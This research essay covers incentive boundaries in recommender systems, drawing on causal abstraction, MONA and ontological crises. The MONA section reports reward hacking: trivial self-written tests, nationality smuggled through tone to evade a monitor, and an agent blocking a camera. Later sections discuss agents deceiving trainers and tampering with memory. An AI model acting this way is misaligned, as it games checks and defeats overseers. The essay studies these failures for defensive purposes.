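The two recommenders behave differently once a designer holds a variable fixed. Suppose a post would raise p, the user's political views, by 1 and leave b, the user's boredom, unchanged. It then raises u and v by about 0.71 each. If a designer mistakes u for political views and holds it fixed, the agent counts only the change in v, which corresponds to a rise of 0.5 in political views and a fall of 0.5 in boredom. So the agent still counts half of its effect on the user's politics, and it also counts a drop in boredom that will not happen.

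Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that observations alone can't identify independent latent variables, whatever continuous distributions they follow. You can convert each of two variables to percentiles, convert the percentiles to points on a bell curve, rotate the pair as above, and then reverse the first two steps. The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, but each is a mixture of both old ones. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out those with well-separated variables without labels. To identify the variables, somebody has to add assumptions about the model or the data.

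Interventions supply some of what is missing. Suppose an election strengthens users' political views but doesn't change their boredom. The distribution of p shifts while that of b stays the same, but the distributions of u and v both shift. An analyst who knows that the election acted on a single variable can therefore rule out u and v. In 2023, Chandler Squires and colleagues proved that when all the relationships are linear, one intervention on each latent variable is enough to identify all of them, and that if any variable lacks one, different models can fit the same data. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved a similar result for nonlinear relationships, using two different interventions on each variable.

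These results identify the variables only up to their order and scale, so a person still has to say which one is opinion. They also assume that each intervention acts directly on only one latent variable. If an event had changed u alone, the same reasoning would have favoured u and v. A platform can hardly arrange such interventions on its users, because a post that changes someone's opinion usually affects her mood too.

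### Testing a variable inside a network

An engineer can change any activation in a network, whereas she can't easily change one thing about a user. She may need to change activations because accuracy doesn't reveal what a network relies on. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) illustrates this with a network that reads handwritten digits in red or green ink. In every image an auditor has seen it process, the ink is red exactly when the digit is large. A network that relies on the ink color would give the same answers on such images as one that relies on the digit, so testing on more of them can't distinguish the two.

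The standard test is an *interchange intervention*. To find out whether some part of the recommender's activations carries the user's opinion, an engineer runs the network on a moderate user and again on a polarised one. She copies that part from the second run into the first and lets the network finish. If the part carries only opinion, the network should choose the posts it would choose for someone with the first user's other traits and the second user's opinion. She uses a simple causal model with a variable for opinion to work out the right answer for many pairs of users. The network's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs on which it gives that answer. If the share is 100%, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for the interventions she tried.

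A designer also has to know which activations to hold fixed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a coarse model and a detailed model can agree under corresponding interventions even if this agreement doesn't show where each coarse variable is in the detailed model. A stricter definition, *constructive* causal abstraction, requires each coarse variable to have its own group of detailed variables.

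Networks often spread a variable over many activations, so researchers first re-describe the activations with an *alignment map*, a reversible function φ. They swap part of the new description and then translate it back:

altered state = φ⁻¹(φ(first run), with one part taken from φ(second run)).

In *distributed alignment search*, a computer adjusts φ to maximize the agreement. Researchers usually allow only rotations because they hypothesize that networks store variables along straight directions.

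Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. No layer of the network loses information about the input.
3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
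4. The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because a hidden state still contains everything about the input, a flexible enough map can compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap. Because every answer is produced by some hidden state, the map can then move the network to a state that gives that answer, so the map in effect carries out the algorithm itself.

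Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. One task presented four items and asked whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. Another gave language models a short story in which one person hands something to another, and asked for the recipient's name.

| Network | Solves the task? | Alignment map | Agreement with the algorithm |
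|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on the puzzle | Yes | Nonlinear | Nearly perfect at every layer |
| The same network before training | No | The most complex nonlinear map | Over 80% |
| Language models before training | No | Nonlinear | Nearly perfect |
| Largest language model after training | Yes | Linear | Nearly perfect |

With linear maps, agreement on the puzzle fell sharply in the third layer, but with nonlinear maps this drop disappeared. The drop had looked like evidence about where the network stores the relevant variables. In the largest language model (410 million parameters), agreement under a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis but that they can't support the intuition with an argument.

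The maps have limits in practice. Agreement stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the puzzle's first item before answering, whichever map the researchers used. They attributed this to the maps being too small. Agreement was also low when they trained a map on stories with one set of names and tested it on stories with another.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies by separating what a network implements from what explains its behaviour. It accepts the theorem and agrees that such a network implements the algorithm, because the map gives an engineer control over the network's output. But an algorithm can be implemented in this sense without explaining much. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, are alike in the way the puzzle requires. If she does this by comparing the pictures in each pair and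 then comparing the results, she should also manage with arrows in place of faces. If she fails, the explanation was wrong, or at least too general. On this view, an abstraction explains a network well if it predicts what the network will do with new inputs or after more training. The paper cites work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

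This reply should persuade a designer, because a boundary has to work for users and posts that nobody has tested. It gives her a reason to reject a map that works only on familiar names, however well it scores. The same paper compares Sutter and colleagues' theorem to Richens and Everitt's, under which a sufficiently adaptable agent must have learned an approximate causal model. Neither theorem restricts how the agent stores the model, so a designer can know that a recommender has learned how posts change opinions without knowing which activations to hold fixed.

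Using only linear maps doesn't remove the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. Nothing in the model reads the neuron, so it can't affect what the model writes. Elsewhere, the model has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can combine the neuron with this direction.

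Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron is at −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and the verb direction is at −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The map treats their sum as one variable, which is −4 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". Swapping the second value into the first sentence raises the sum by 6. The map splits this increase equally between the neuron and the verb direction, so the verb direction moves from −1 to 2 and the model writes "are" instead of "is". An engineer might conclude that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, although the link exists only in the map.

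The researchers call such a variable a *parasite feature*. They found examples in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. For the recommender, a map might link one direction that only separates polarised users from moderate ones with another that promotes political posts. The result would look like an opinion variable, and the designer could hold it fixed without affecting whatever the recommender actually uses.

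Researchers use *sparse autoencoders* to look for variables without first guessing what those variables are. The autoencoders break activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and some researchers hoped that the list would be complete and its features indivisible. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued against this in 2025. When they moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, some of the features carried information that the smaller one lacked, so the smaller list was incomplete. When they applied a second autoencoder to the features of the first, many features split into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

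Leask and colleagues still consider the method useful and suggest choosing an autoencoder size that suits the task. If a designer picks a larger autoencoder, a feature for political opinion may split in two, so she can't assume that there is a final list of features.

Even a correctly located variable represents only the network's estimate of the user's opinion, and that estimate may be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats the possibility of such mistakes as part of what it means to represent something. If the recommender classifies quiet users as moderate, an objective that holds its estimate at "moderate" can leave their real opinions unprotected. The designer therefore also needs evidence, such as a survey, that the estimate tracks users' real opinions.

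### Boundaries that don't refer to the network's variables

A designer who can't find the activations that represent opinion can instead draw the boundary around something she can already identify. Some of the methods in earlier sections do this.

| Where the boundary goes | Example | What it protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input channel | Holtman's agent plans as though it can't change the signal from its terminal | The signal | The terminal itself |
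| A gradient path | A stop-gradient leaves one route of influence out of the training update | Against learning from that route | Influence that training rewards in some other way |
| A physical component | A locked chip stores the reward code | The code | The sensors that supply its data |
| A time step | An agent optimises each step's reward separately | Later states, from deliberate influence | Anything that pays off within the step |

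Influence can bypass a gradient path, as it does in the population-based training that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike used in their recommender simulation. This training copies the best networks over the worst without using a gradient, so a stop-gradient would not have removed the advantage of making users more predictable.

*MONA* gives the fullest account of a boundary in time. Its name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state s learns to choose the action a that maximises

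r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

Under MONA it maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives it without seeing how the action turned out. Foresight then comes from the overseer's predictions, not from the agent's experience of what pays. The designer doesn't need to find any variable in the network or choose a default value for it, because later states drop out of the objective altogether.

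Suppose the recommender runs for two days, and all users start out moderate but their opinions shift overnight. Political posts get 3 clicks per hundred on the first day and 9 on the second, once everyone is polarised. Apolitical posts get 5 and then 4.7. An ordinary agent compares the two-day totals, 12 and 9.7, and shows political posts. A MONA agent with no approval reward compares only the first day's 3 and 5, and shows apolitical posts. But if the overseer's approval is her forecast of the second day's clicks, the MONA agent also compares 12 with 9.7 and shows political posts. It also shows them if she values political posts as news and adds 3 to their first-day score, which makes it 6 against 5.

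The overseer's judgement therefore replaces the diagram's variable for opinion. A boundary in time excludes every later effect, good or bad, and she decides which to put back. If she doesn't notice that political posts polarise people, the agent may polarise them with her approval, though it has no reason to look for ways of polarising them that she can't foresee.

*MONA* reports three experiments on *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designer would not want. Both methods received the same rewards in the main comparisons.

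In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An automatic judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests so simple that a poor program could pass them. It earned more reward than it did with MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

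The second experiment used invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while her cash flow did so 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without nationality and then decide using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality, and got much worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities and nothing else. The MONA model was about as accurate as possible without nationality, and the swap made no difference.

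The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through tone. They suggest that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

In the third experiment, an agent on a grid got a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view with one box and then pushed both into the hole. Protecting the reward code would not have stopped this, because the agent tampered with what the camera could see. The MONA agent pushed one box into the hole, as intended.

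The boundary failed when approval depended on outcomes, even though observing outcomes would seem to make an overseer better informed. The researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval for the rewritten application. The model being trained then learned to write in a tone that steered the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

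MONA's main drawback is that it gives up good strategies along with bad ones. *MONA* gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, whose 37th move in a 2016 game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the true future value of each action under optimal play. If the approval instead equals the value of letting a human expert carry on after the action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Neither result helps much when nobody can estimate those values. The researchers didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

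The method also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Designers therefore have to keep steps short enough for the overseer to evaluate, but a very capable agent might do serious harm even in a short step. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action. Removing an incentive to hack does not guarantee that the agent won't hack, since it could stumble on the first part of a longer hack or have picked up a tendency to hack from earlier training.

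### Changing the variable's effects and retraining

A designer can check any kind of boundary by changing the environment and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes too. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who runs his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If somebody replaced his lawn with grass that needs less water, he would presumably water it less. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed defining agents as systems that adapt in this way, changing their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

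To represent adaptation, MacDermott and colleagues give each variable in a causal graph a second node for its *mechanism*, the rule by which it responds to its causes. The grass's mechanism determines how green the grass gets for a given amount of water, and the sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's policy. An arrow from the grass's mechanism to the sprinkler's means that Mr Jones adapts his policy to a change in the type of grass.

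For the recommender, a designer could change how opinion affects clicks in a simulator, retrain the system there and compare its choices. The results need careful interpretation, as the invented figures show. Each bracket gives the score of the chosen posts, then the score of the alternative.

| Change in the simulator | Click-maximiser | Path-specific recommender |
|---|---|---|
| None | Political (9 against 4.7) | Apolitical (4.7 against 3.6) |
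| Polarised users click on 4% of political posts, not 9% | Apolitical (4.7 against 4) | Apolitical (4.7 against 3.1) |
| Polarised users click on 25% of political posts | Political (25 against 4.7) | Political (5.2 against 4.7) |
| Political posts polarise no more users than apolitical ones do | Apolitical (4.7 against 3.6) | Apolitical (4.7 against 3.6) |

In the second row, only the click-maximiser adapts, because polarising users no longer gets it more clicks. In the third, only the path-specific recommender adapts. It is responding to the one user in ten who becomes polarised anyway, and its boundary allows that response. An engineer who ran only the third test and took adaptation as a sign of a bad incentive would blame the wrong system.

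The last row gives a cleaner test because it changes the effect that the recommender is supposed to ignore, which doesn't enter the path-specific score. If the retrained system changes its choices, something in it depended on that effect.

This version can also detect the failure that Armstrong and Gorman described, in which a system attributes clicks to users' political knowledge when the real cause is polarisation. Such a system shows political posts even with opinion held fixed. In a simulator where the posts still inform users but no longer polarise them, users click on 3.6% of political posts instead of 9%. After retraining, the system switches to apolitical posts, which shows that it had been relying on polarisation for the clicks it attributed to political knowledge.

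A system that doesn't adapt may still have the incentive. If political posts polarised 60% of users instead of all of them, the expected number of clicks would still be 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6, and the click-maximiser would keep showing those posts. It switches only when the share falls below about 28%, so a designer who tried only small changes would miss the incentive. A system can also pass and still do harm. In the variant where moderate users already like political posts, the path-specific recommender polarises everyone as a side effect. It passes because it would choose the same posts even if they stopped polarising people.

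Retraining produces a new policy, so the test also evaluates the training method. The network already in use may have learned something that only coincided with its objective during training, and may behave differently when conditions change. Engineers can change a deployed network's inputs without retraining it, as the researchers did when they swapped applicants' nationalities. This shows what the network responds to now, but not how it would have developed if polarising users had stopped paying.

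The designer can run these tests without finding opinion inside the network, but she needs a simulator that includes opinion. MacDermott and colleagues note that whether something counts as an agent depends on the variables in the model. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. Similarly, if the simulator leaves out loneliness, a recommender could pass every test involving political opinion and still gain by making its users lonelier.

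## Whether the boundary survives a change of ontology

An agent's *ontology* is the set of variables and kinds of thing that its model uses to describe the world. A designer who tells a recommender to ignore its effect on "opinion" is relying on the ontology it has at the time. Even if the recommender passes every test, it may later learn a better model of its users. If the new model has no variable for opinion, somebody has to work out what the instruction now covers.

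How hard that is depends on what has changed.

| Change | Example | What happens to a rule that holds opinion fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A variable splits | Opinion turns out to be two things, strong views about policy and dislike of the other side | The rule can cover both parts or only one |
| Variables merge | Opinion and mood turn out to be two signs of one thing, agitation | Covering agitation also leaves out effects on mood, and not covering it leaves opinion unprotected |
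| A new variable cuts across the old one | The new model sorts users by trust in institutions, and some moderate users have as little trust as the polarised ones | No new variable matches the old one |
| A new causal path appears | Opinion is the same as before, but posts turn out to affect it through friends as well | The rule names the right variable but may miss the new path |

Splitting a variable causes the fewest problems, because holding both parts fixed covers everything the old rule covered. The other three changes can produce a rule that protects too much, too little, or something nobody intended.

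### Ontological crises

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied the same problem for goals. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, which may not refer to atoms. It can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy its goal, and it can't plan until it works this out. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*.

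One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, maximises the numbers that arrive on its reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. Similarly, tying a held-fixed boundary to a time step or a piece of hardware keeps the boundary stable when the model changes, but it may not track what the builders care about.

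De Blanc instead looked for a systematic way to translate a goal from one model to another. The method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent sees something that depends on that state. Each model therefore consists of a table T(x) of transition probabilities for each action x, and a table A of probabilities for what the agent sees in each state.

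The method uses a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a map ψ in the other direction. If the old model has a utility for each of its states, the utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it might correspond to, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns them.

A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, one should be able to translate the present state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate it back. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc measured the errors by *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. The best maps minimise the sum

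Σ over x of D(T_new(x) ‖ ψ T_old(x) φ) + D(A_new ‖ A_old φ) + Σ over x of D(T_old(x) ‖ φ T_new(x) ψ) + D(A_old ‖ A_new ψ).

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. It has always believed that the corridor has four cells but discovers that there are five. A program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. It got stuck in several different places, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

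| New cell | Old cell it translates to | Chance of returning to the same new cell after translation into the old model and back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.715 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The goal survives the change intact, because the right end of the old corridor translates to the right end of the new one. The agent gives that cell a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect.

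De Blanc also remarked that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends of the corridor, but the middle cell is recovered only about a quarter of the time. This doesn't affect the goal, which doesn't mention the middle cell.

### A boundary through the middle cell

A boundary may fare worse under a change of ontology. De Blanc did not discuss boundaries, so the following is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the corridor is a scale of political opinion, with the mildest views at its left end and the most extreme at its right end. The designer has drawn a line between the second and third of the four old positions. If a post would move a user across the line, the recommender scores the post as though she had stayed where she was, but it counts any change that keeps her on the same side.

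Each step to the right brings 2 more clicks per hundred posts, but posts that shift users' positions are less popular and lose half a click. The recommender considers one step at a time. In the old model, moving a user from the second position to the third scores −0.5, so the recommender does not move her.

The new model has five positions, and the scores depend on which side of the line the middle one is on.

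| Where the middle position belongs | Score for moving a user from position 2 to 3 | Score for moving her from position 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| On the moderate side | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| On the extreme side | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Half on each side, as in de Blanc's translation | about +0.5 | about +0.5 |

If the middle position is definitely on one side, one of the moves has a negative score, and a user who starts at position 2 never gets past the middle position. If the translation puts it half on each side, both moves have positive scores, and the recommender takes her from position 2 to position 4, which is what the designer drew the line to prevent.

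Averaging does little harm to a goal, because half the value of being somewhere is still a sensible value. But if an arrow is only half cut, the agent still counts half of an effect it was supposed to ignore, which may be enough to make that effect worth causing.

The designer could round the answer, but nothing in the models favors either direction. The corridor is symmetrical, and swapping left and right exchanges the two old cells while leaving the new middle cell in place. De Blanc required the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, so we should expect an even split. To choose a side, the designer has to return to the line's purpose, such as keeping people on speaking terms with their families, and find out whether users in the middle position are still on speaking terms with theirs.

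De Blanc called the method ad hoc and presented it as a way to open the subject. It would take too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. It also compares the models only under the agent's own actions, so it can miss a disagreement between them about what would happen if a friend changed a user's mind.

### When one model's variable must reappear in another

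If some variables are bound to reappear in any good model, a designer could draw the boundary around those. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for such variables in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. Here, Alice can be the old model and Bob the new one.

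Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the observations. Alice's variable Λ has to meet two conditions.

- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: each part alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. One small region is enough to estimate the temperature accurately, which gives redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motions of molecules in two well-separated regions are unrelated, which gives mediation.

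Bob's latent variable also has to satisfy mediation, because the theorem assumes that his model fully explains how the two parts are connected. The main step of the proof is that all the information X₁ and X₂ share must then pass through Bob's variable. Alice's variable can be read off from either part, so it belongs to that shared information, and Bob's variable must therefore determine it.

The converse is also true. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in that case, X₁ must determine it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's variable too. The redundancy condition is that X₁ and X₂ each determine her variable. Alice can therefore guarantee the translation if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

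The result tolerates some error. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does it again. The two majorities nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority.

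This would be far better for a designer than a translation found by trial and error. If opinion were a natural latent, no acceptable new model could lose it by merging it with something else or cutting across it, although the model might spread it over several new variables. The designer could compute the old variable from the new ones and hold it fixed as before.

### Whether preferences qualify

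The theorem assumes that the two models agree about the observations, but agents often change their models because the old one predicted badly. For example, after de Blanc's agent takes three steps to the right from the left end of the corridor, the old model predicts that the agent will see the right end and the new model predicts that it won't.

The models only need to agree about X₁ and X₂, but near-agreement about them isn't always enough. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell describe a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message,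 and the second's is empty.

A commenter doubted that this was a fault in the theory, since one decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up the brain. But whether or not the change is right, a modest amount of evidence could remove the variable that the designer of a boundary was relying on. Wentworth and Lorell found another way to construct the latent variables that works much better in this example, but they call the general bound they proved for it mediocre, and it gets worse as the number of observations grows.

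The theorem also assumes the agents have agreed on how to divide the observations into X₁ and X₂. Two regions of the container are an obvious choice for a gas. If the observations concern a user's opinion, the parts could be her clicks this week and next week, or her clicks and her survey answers, and each division may pick out a different variable.

In the invented recommender, a moderate user clicks on 5% of apolitical posts and a polarised user on 2%. Political posts would reveal more, but they would also polarise the user. After 100 apolitical posts, the best guess is that a user is polarised only if she has clicked on none of them, and this misses 87% of polarised users. After 1,000 posts, the best guess is right more than 99% of the time. So redundancy between two batches of clicks requires both batches to be large. Wentworth and Lorell also recommend large batches for rolls of a biased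 die. But unlike a die's bias, a user's opinion may change while the platform is still collecting the clicks it needs to infer it.

In another example, Wentworth and Lorell expect the natural latent between an early and a late state of a long-running process to be whatever the process conserves. A preference that a recommender can change isn't conserved, so comparing observations over time tends to pick out the features of a user that need the least protection, such as her native language. Comparing clicks and survey answers from the same afternoon would avoid this, but her mood and spare time may affect both. Her opinion alone then doesn't meet the mediation condition, and the variable that does has to include her mood and spare time as well.

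Reward code is a better candidate for a natural latent. If two servers hold copies of the code, either copy determines it, and the rest of one server's memory may have little to do with the rest of the other's. The code stops being a natural latent if somebody alters one copy, but a designer would want to detect that event.

A newer theory by Sam Eisenstat, *condensation*, allows for latent variables in several pieces, each labelled with the group of observations it helps to explain. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) notes that the theory's goals and methods resemble those of natural latents. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* gives the example of 36 points in four clusters, which form two pairs. The best model has a piece for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each pair, and one for the shape that all the clusters share.

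If two models both divide the data perfectly by the theory's standard, each piece of one is a function of the matching piece of the other together with every piece that explains a larger group containing the same observations. The natural latents result is the special case with only one piece. Suppose opinion explains a user's political clicks and survey answers, while mood explains those and everything else the user does. The theorem would guarantee that a designer can recover opinion and mood together in the new model, but not opinion by itself. This helps with split variables, because the designer can hold the whole bundle fixed, but not if she wants the recommender to get credit for cheering people up.

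### A new path to an old variable

Even a perfect translation only identifies which variable the agent should protect. Suppose researchers discover that political posts polarise people by two paths. Of the nine users in ten who would otherwise have stayed moderate, half change their minds on reading the posts, and half only after discussing them with friends. Political posts still polarise everyone and still get 9 clicks per hundred, so all the old forecasts hold. Opinion is still the same variable, so it translates as itself.

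If the designer stored the boundary as an instruction to delete the arrow from posts to opinion, the recommender now deletes one path and keeps the new one. If the new path carries half of the effect, the recommender calculates that 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of users become polarised, and political posts score 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 9 = 6.3. Apolitical posts score 4.7, so the recommender shows political posts. It does so whenever the new path carries more than about a fifth of the effect.

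The boundary would have held if the designer had defined it by the variable instead of the arrow. Farquhar and colleagues' objective uses the opinion the user would have under the default action. If the recommender recomputes that opinion with its latest model, the calculation excludes both the direct path and the path through friends, and political posts score 3.6 again. So a designer should name the variable and the default where she can, instead of listing arrows.

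This works only if the agent cannot influence the estimate of the default opinion, even indirectly. Suppose the platform can't observe what a user would have thought and estimates it from her friends' opinions. This is reasonable as long as the recommender doesn't affect her friends. Once the recommender learns that its posts start arguments among them, it can raise the estimate by polarising them. A higher estimate makes political posts score better, so the incentive returns even though nobody has changed the boundary.

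A related problem arises when an agent can't observe some of the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues note that the objective then has to block the paths through the hidden part as well. The agent can't compute its own score in this case, though a designer who knows the hidden state can. If neither of them has discovered the path, nobody can compute the score.

The designer also may not want to cut every new path. Suppose some users change their opinions because they learn facts from the posts. The old model had a single arrow from posts to opinion, so the designer never had to decide whether such learning counts as manipulation. Holding opinion fixed also excludes the effect of honest information. In the new model she can separate the two, but neither the old instruction nor any translation of it determines whether she should. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems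 require knowledge of meta-preferences* would have her ask the users which of these changes they endorse.

### Why partial agents exist at all

So far we have assumed that the agent applies its boundary faithfully and asked what the boundary covers. We can also ask whether an agent that keeps learning would keep its boundary. *Partial Agency*, Demski's essay on agents that optimise through only some channels of influence, presents this as a paradox. Such agents are everywhere, even though evolution, markets and machine learning all favour whatever gets more of something. A process that rewards success through only certain channels seems unable to detect when agents use the others, so it couldn't stop them. An agent that used every channel should then do better and take over.

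Demski tentatively answered that selection produces partial agents by default. On this view, it is a mistake to start from a full agent and add carefully balanced incentives to make it indifferent to some channel. Learning requires doing roughly the same thing many times and getting feedback, so it divides experience into episodes, and a learner gets little credit for how its behaviour in one episode affects the next. Even methods designed for long-term goals usually discount distant rewards. Demski said he didn't know of any way of learning that encourages full agency, though he didn't rule one out.

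One commenter traced partial agency to the common assumption that data points are independent. Demski replied with an example that doesn't need this assumption, *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those that predict well. As in supervised learning, manipulation isn't rewarded. A hypothesis might make slightly worse predictions now that make the world easier to predict later. It would lose weight to hypotheses that predict well now and also benefit from the easier world. Demski called these competing hypotheses parasites. Eventually the manipulative hypothesis would have too little influence on the output to manipulate anything.

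The argument depends on whether parasites can share the benefit. In Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulated recommender, each network normally keeps the users it has shaped, so a network that makes its users more predictable also keeps the reward for doing so. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the system by default gradually makes its users' tastes more predictable. Context swapping creates parasites by giving other networks access to the more predictable users, but it didn't solve the problem in content recommendation. So selection produces partial agency by default in some settings, but it produced the opposite in the setting closest to the recommender.

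Demski also discussed evolution, where partial agency can be harmful too. A gene can spread by lowering the reproduction of organisms that don't carry it, even if the whole population shrinks. So a process that ignores some effects doesn't necessarily ignore the ones a designer would want it to.

### Whether reasoning would undo it

The commenter who had raised independence was not optimistic about designing partial agents, because a system that can reason can go through the same argument about what its training left out. If it is really trying to maximise some simple function of the history of the universe, it should conclude that it would do better by using every channel, and move towards full agency. Demski claimed only that people can encourage partial agency as long as the rules of the game stay in place, and he agreed that a very intelligent organism, such as a human being, can change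 the rules. The commenter accepted this but expected any restriction people could enforce this way to either handicap powerful systems too much or fail.

The objection applies only to a system whose goal is a function of what actually happens, and a path-specific score isn't one. Reasoning strengthens a boundary that is part of an agent's goal, but weakens one that only describes how the agent has behaved so far. Suppose the recommender considers rewriting itself as an ordinary click-maximiser, which would show political posts. If it evaluates that choice with its own score, it holds users' opinions at their default and finds that the successor would get 3.6 clicks per hundred instead of 4.7, so it has a reason to stay as it is. A recommender whose goal is clicks, and which has merely never been rewarded for polarising people, would predict 9 clicks per hundred and make the change.

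A designer may not be able to tell from training which of the two they have built. Another commenter pointed out that a full agent can imitate a short-sighted one, either because its goal discounts the future or because it is deceiving its trainers. Selection would then favour the full agent too. The commenter also suspected that full agency requires a simpler algorithm than partial agency, and that many learning methods favour simplicity. Demski agreed that strategic manipulators might be common in practice for this reason. He thought a theory could still show that they lose in the long run if the process discourages manipulation, though such a result would be of little help to a platform that stops training after a few weeks.

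### When a goal moves to a duplicate

An agent might also lose its boundary without reasoning about whether to keep it. In the discussion of Demski's essay, a commenter imagined an AI system that continually improves its model of the world and has a marker on one concept, X, that makes X its goal. X is "accurate answers to our questions", as the designers intended. As the system learns about itself, it forms another concept, Y, for the contents of the memory location where its computer stores the correct answer. It finds that X and Y always have the same value and links them. Depending on how the system works, the marker may then spread to Y or move from X to Y. The system's goal would then include having certain bits in memory, which it might achieve by tampering. This could happen after training has ended, when no reward encourages it. If training continued, labelling errors would make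 the problem worse, because the stored answer would match the training signal better than the true answer does.

Others in the discussion disagreed about how likely a system would be to come to care about its own memory. One participant expected learned goals to be simple and easy to define from the system's inputs, as pain is for an animal. In this participant's view, caring about a memory location would be more like caring about the spread of one's DNA, which requires a complicated model of the world. Wei Dai answered that simpler goals would also score worse if the training data were varied enough, so further training might eventually replace them.

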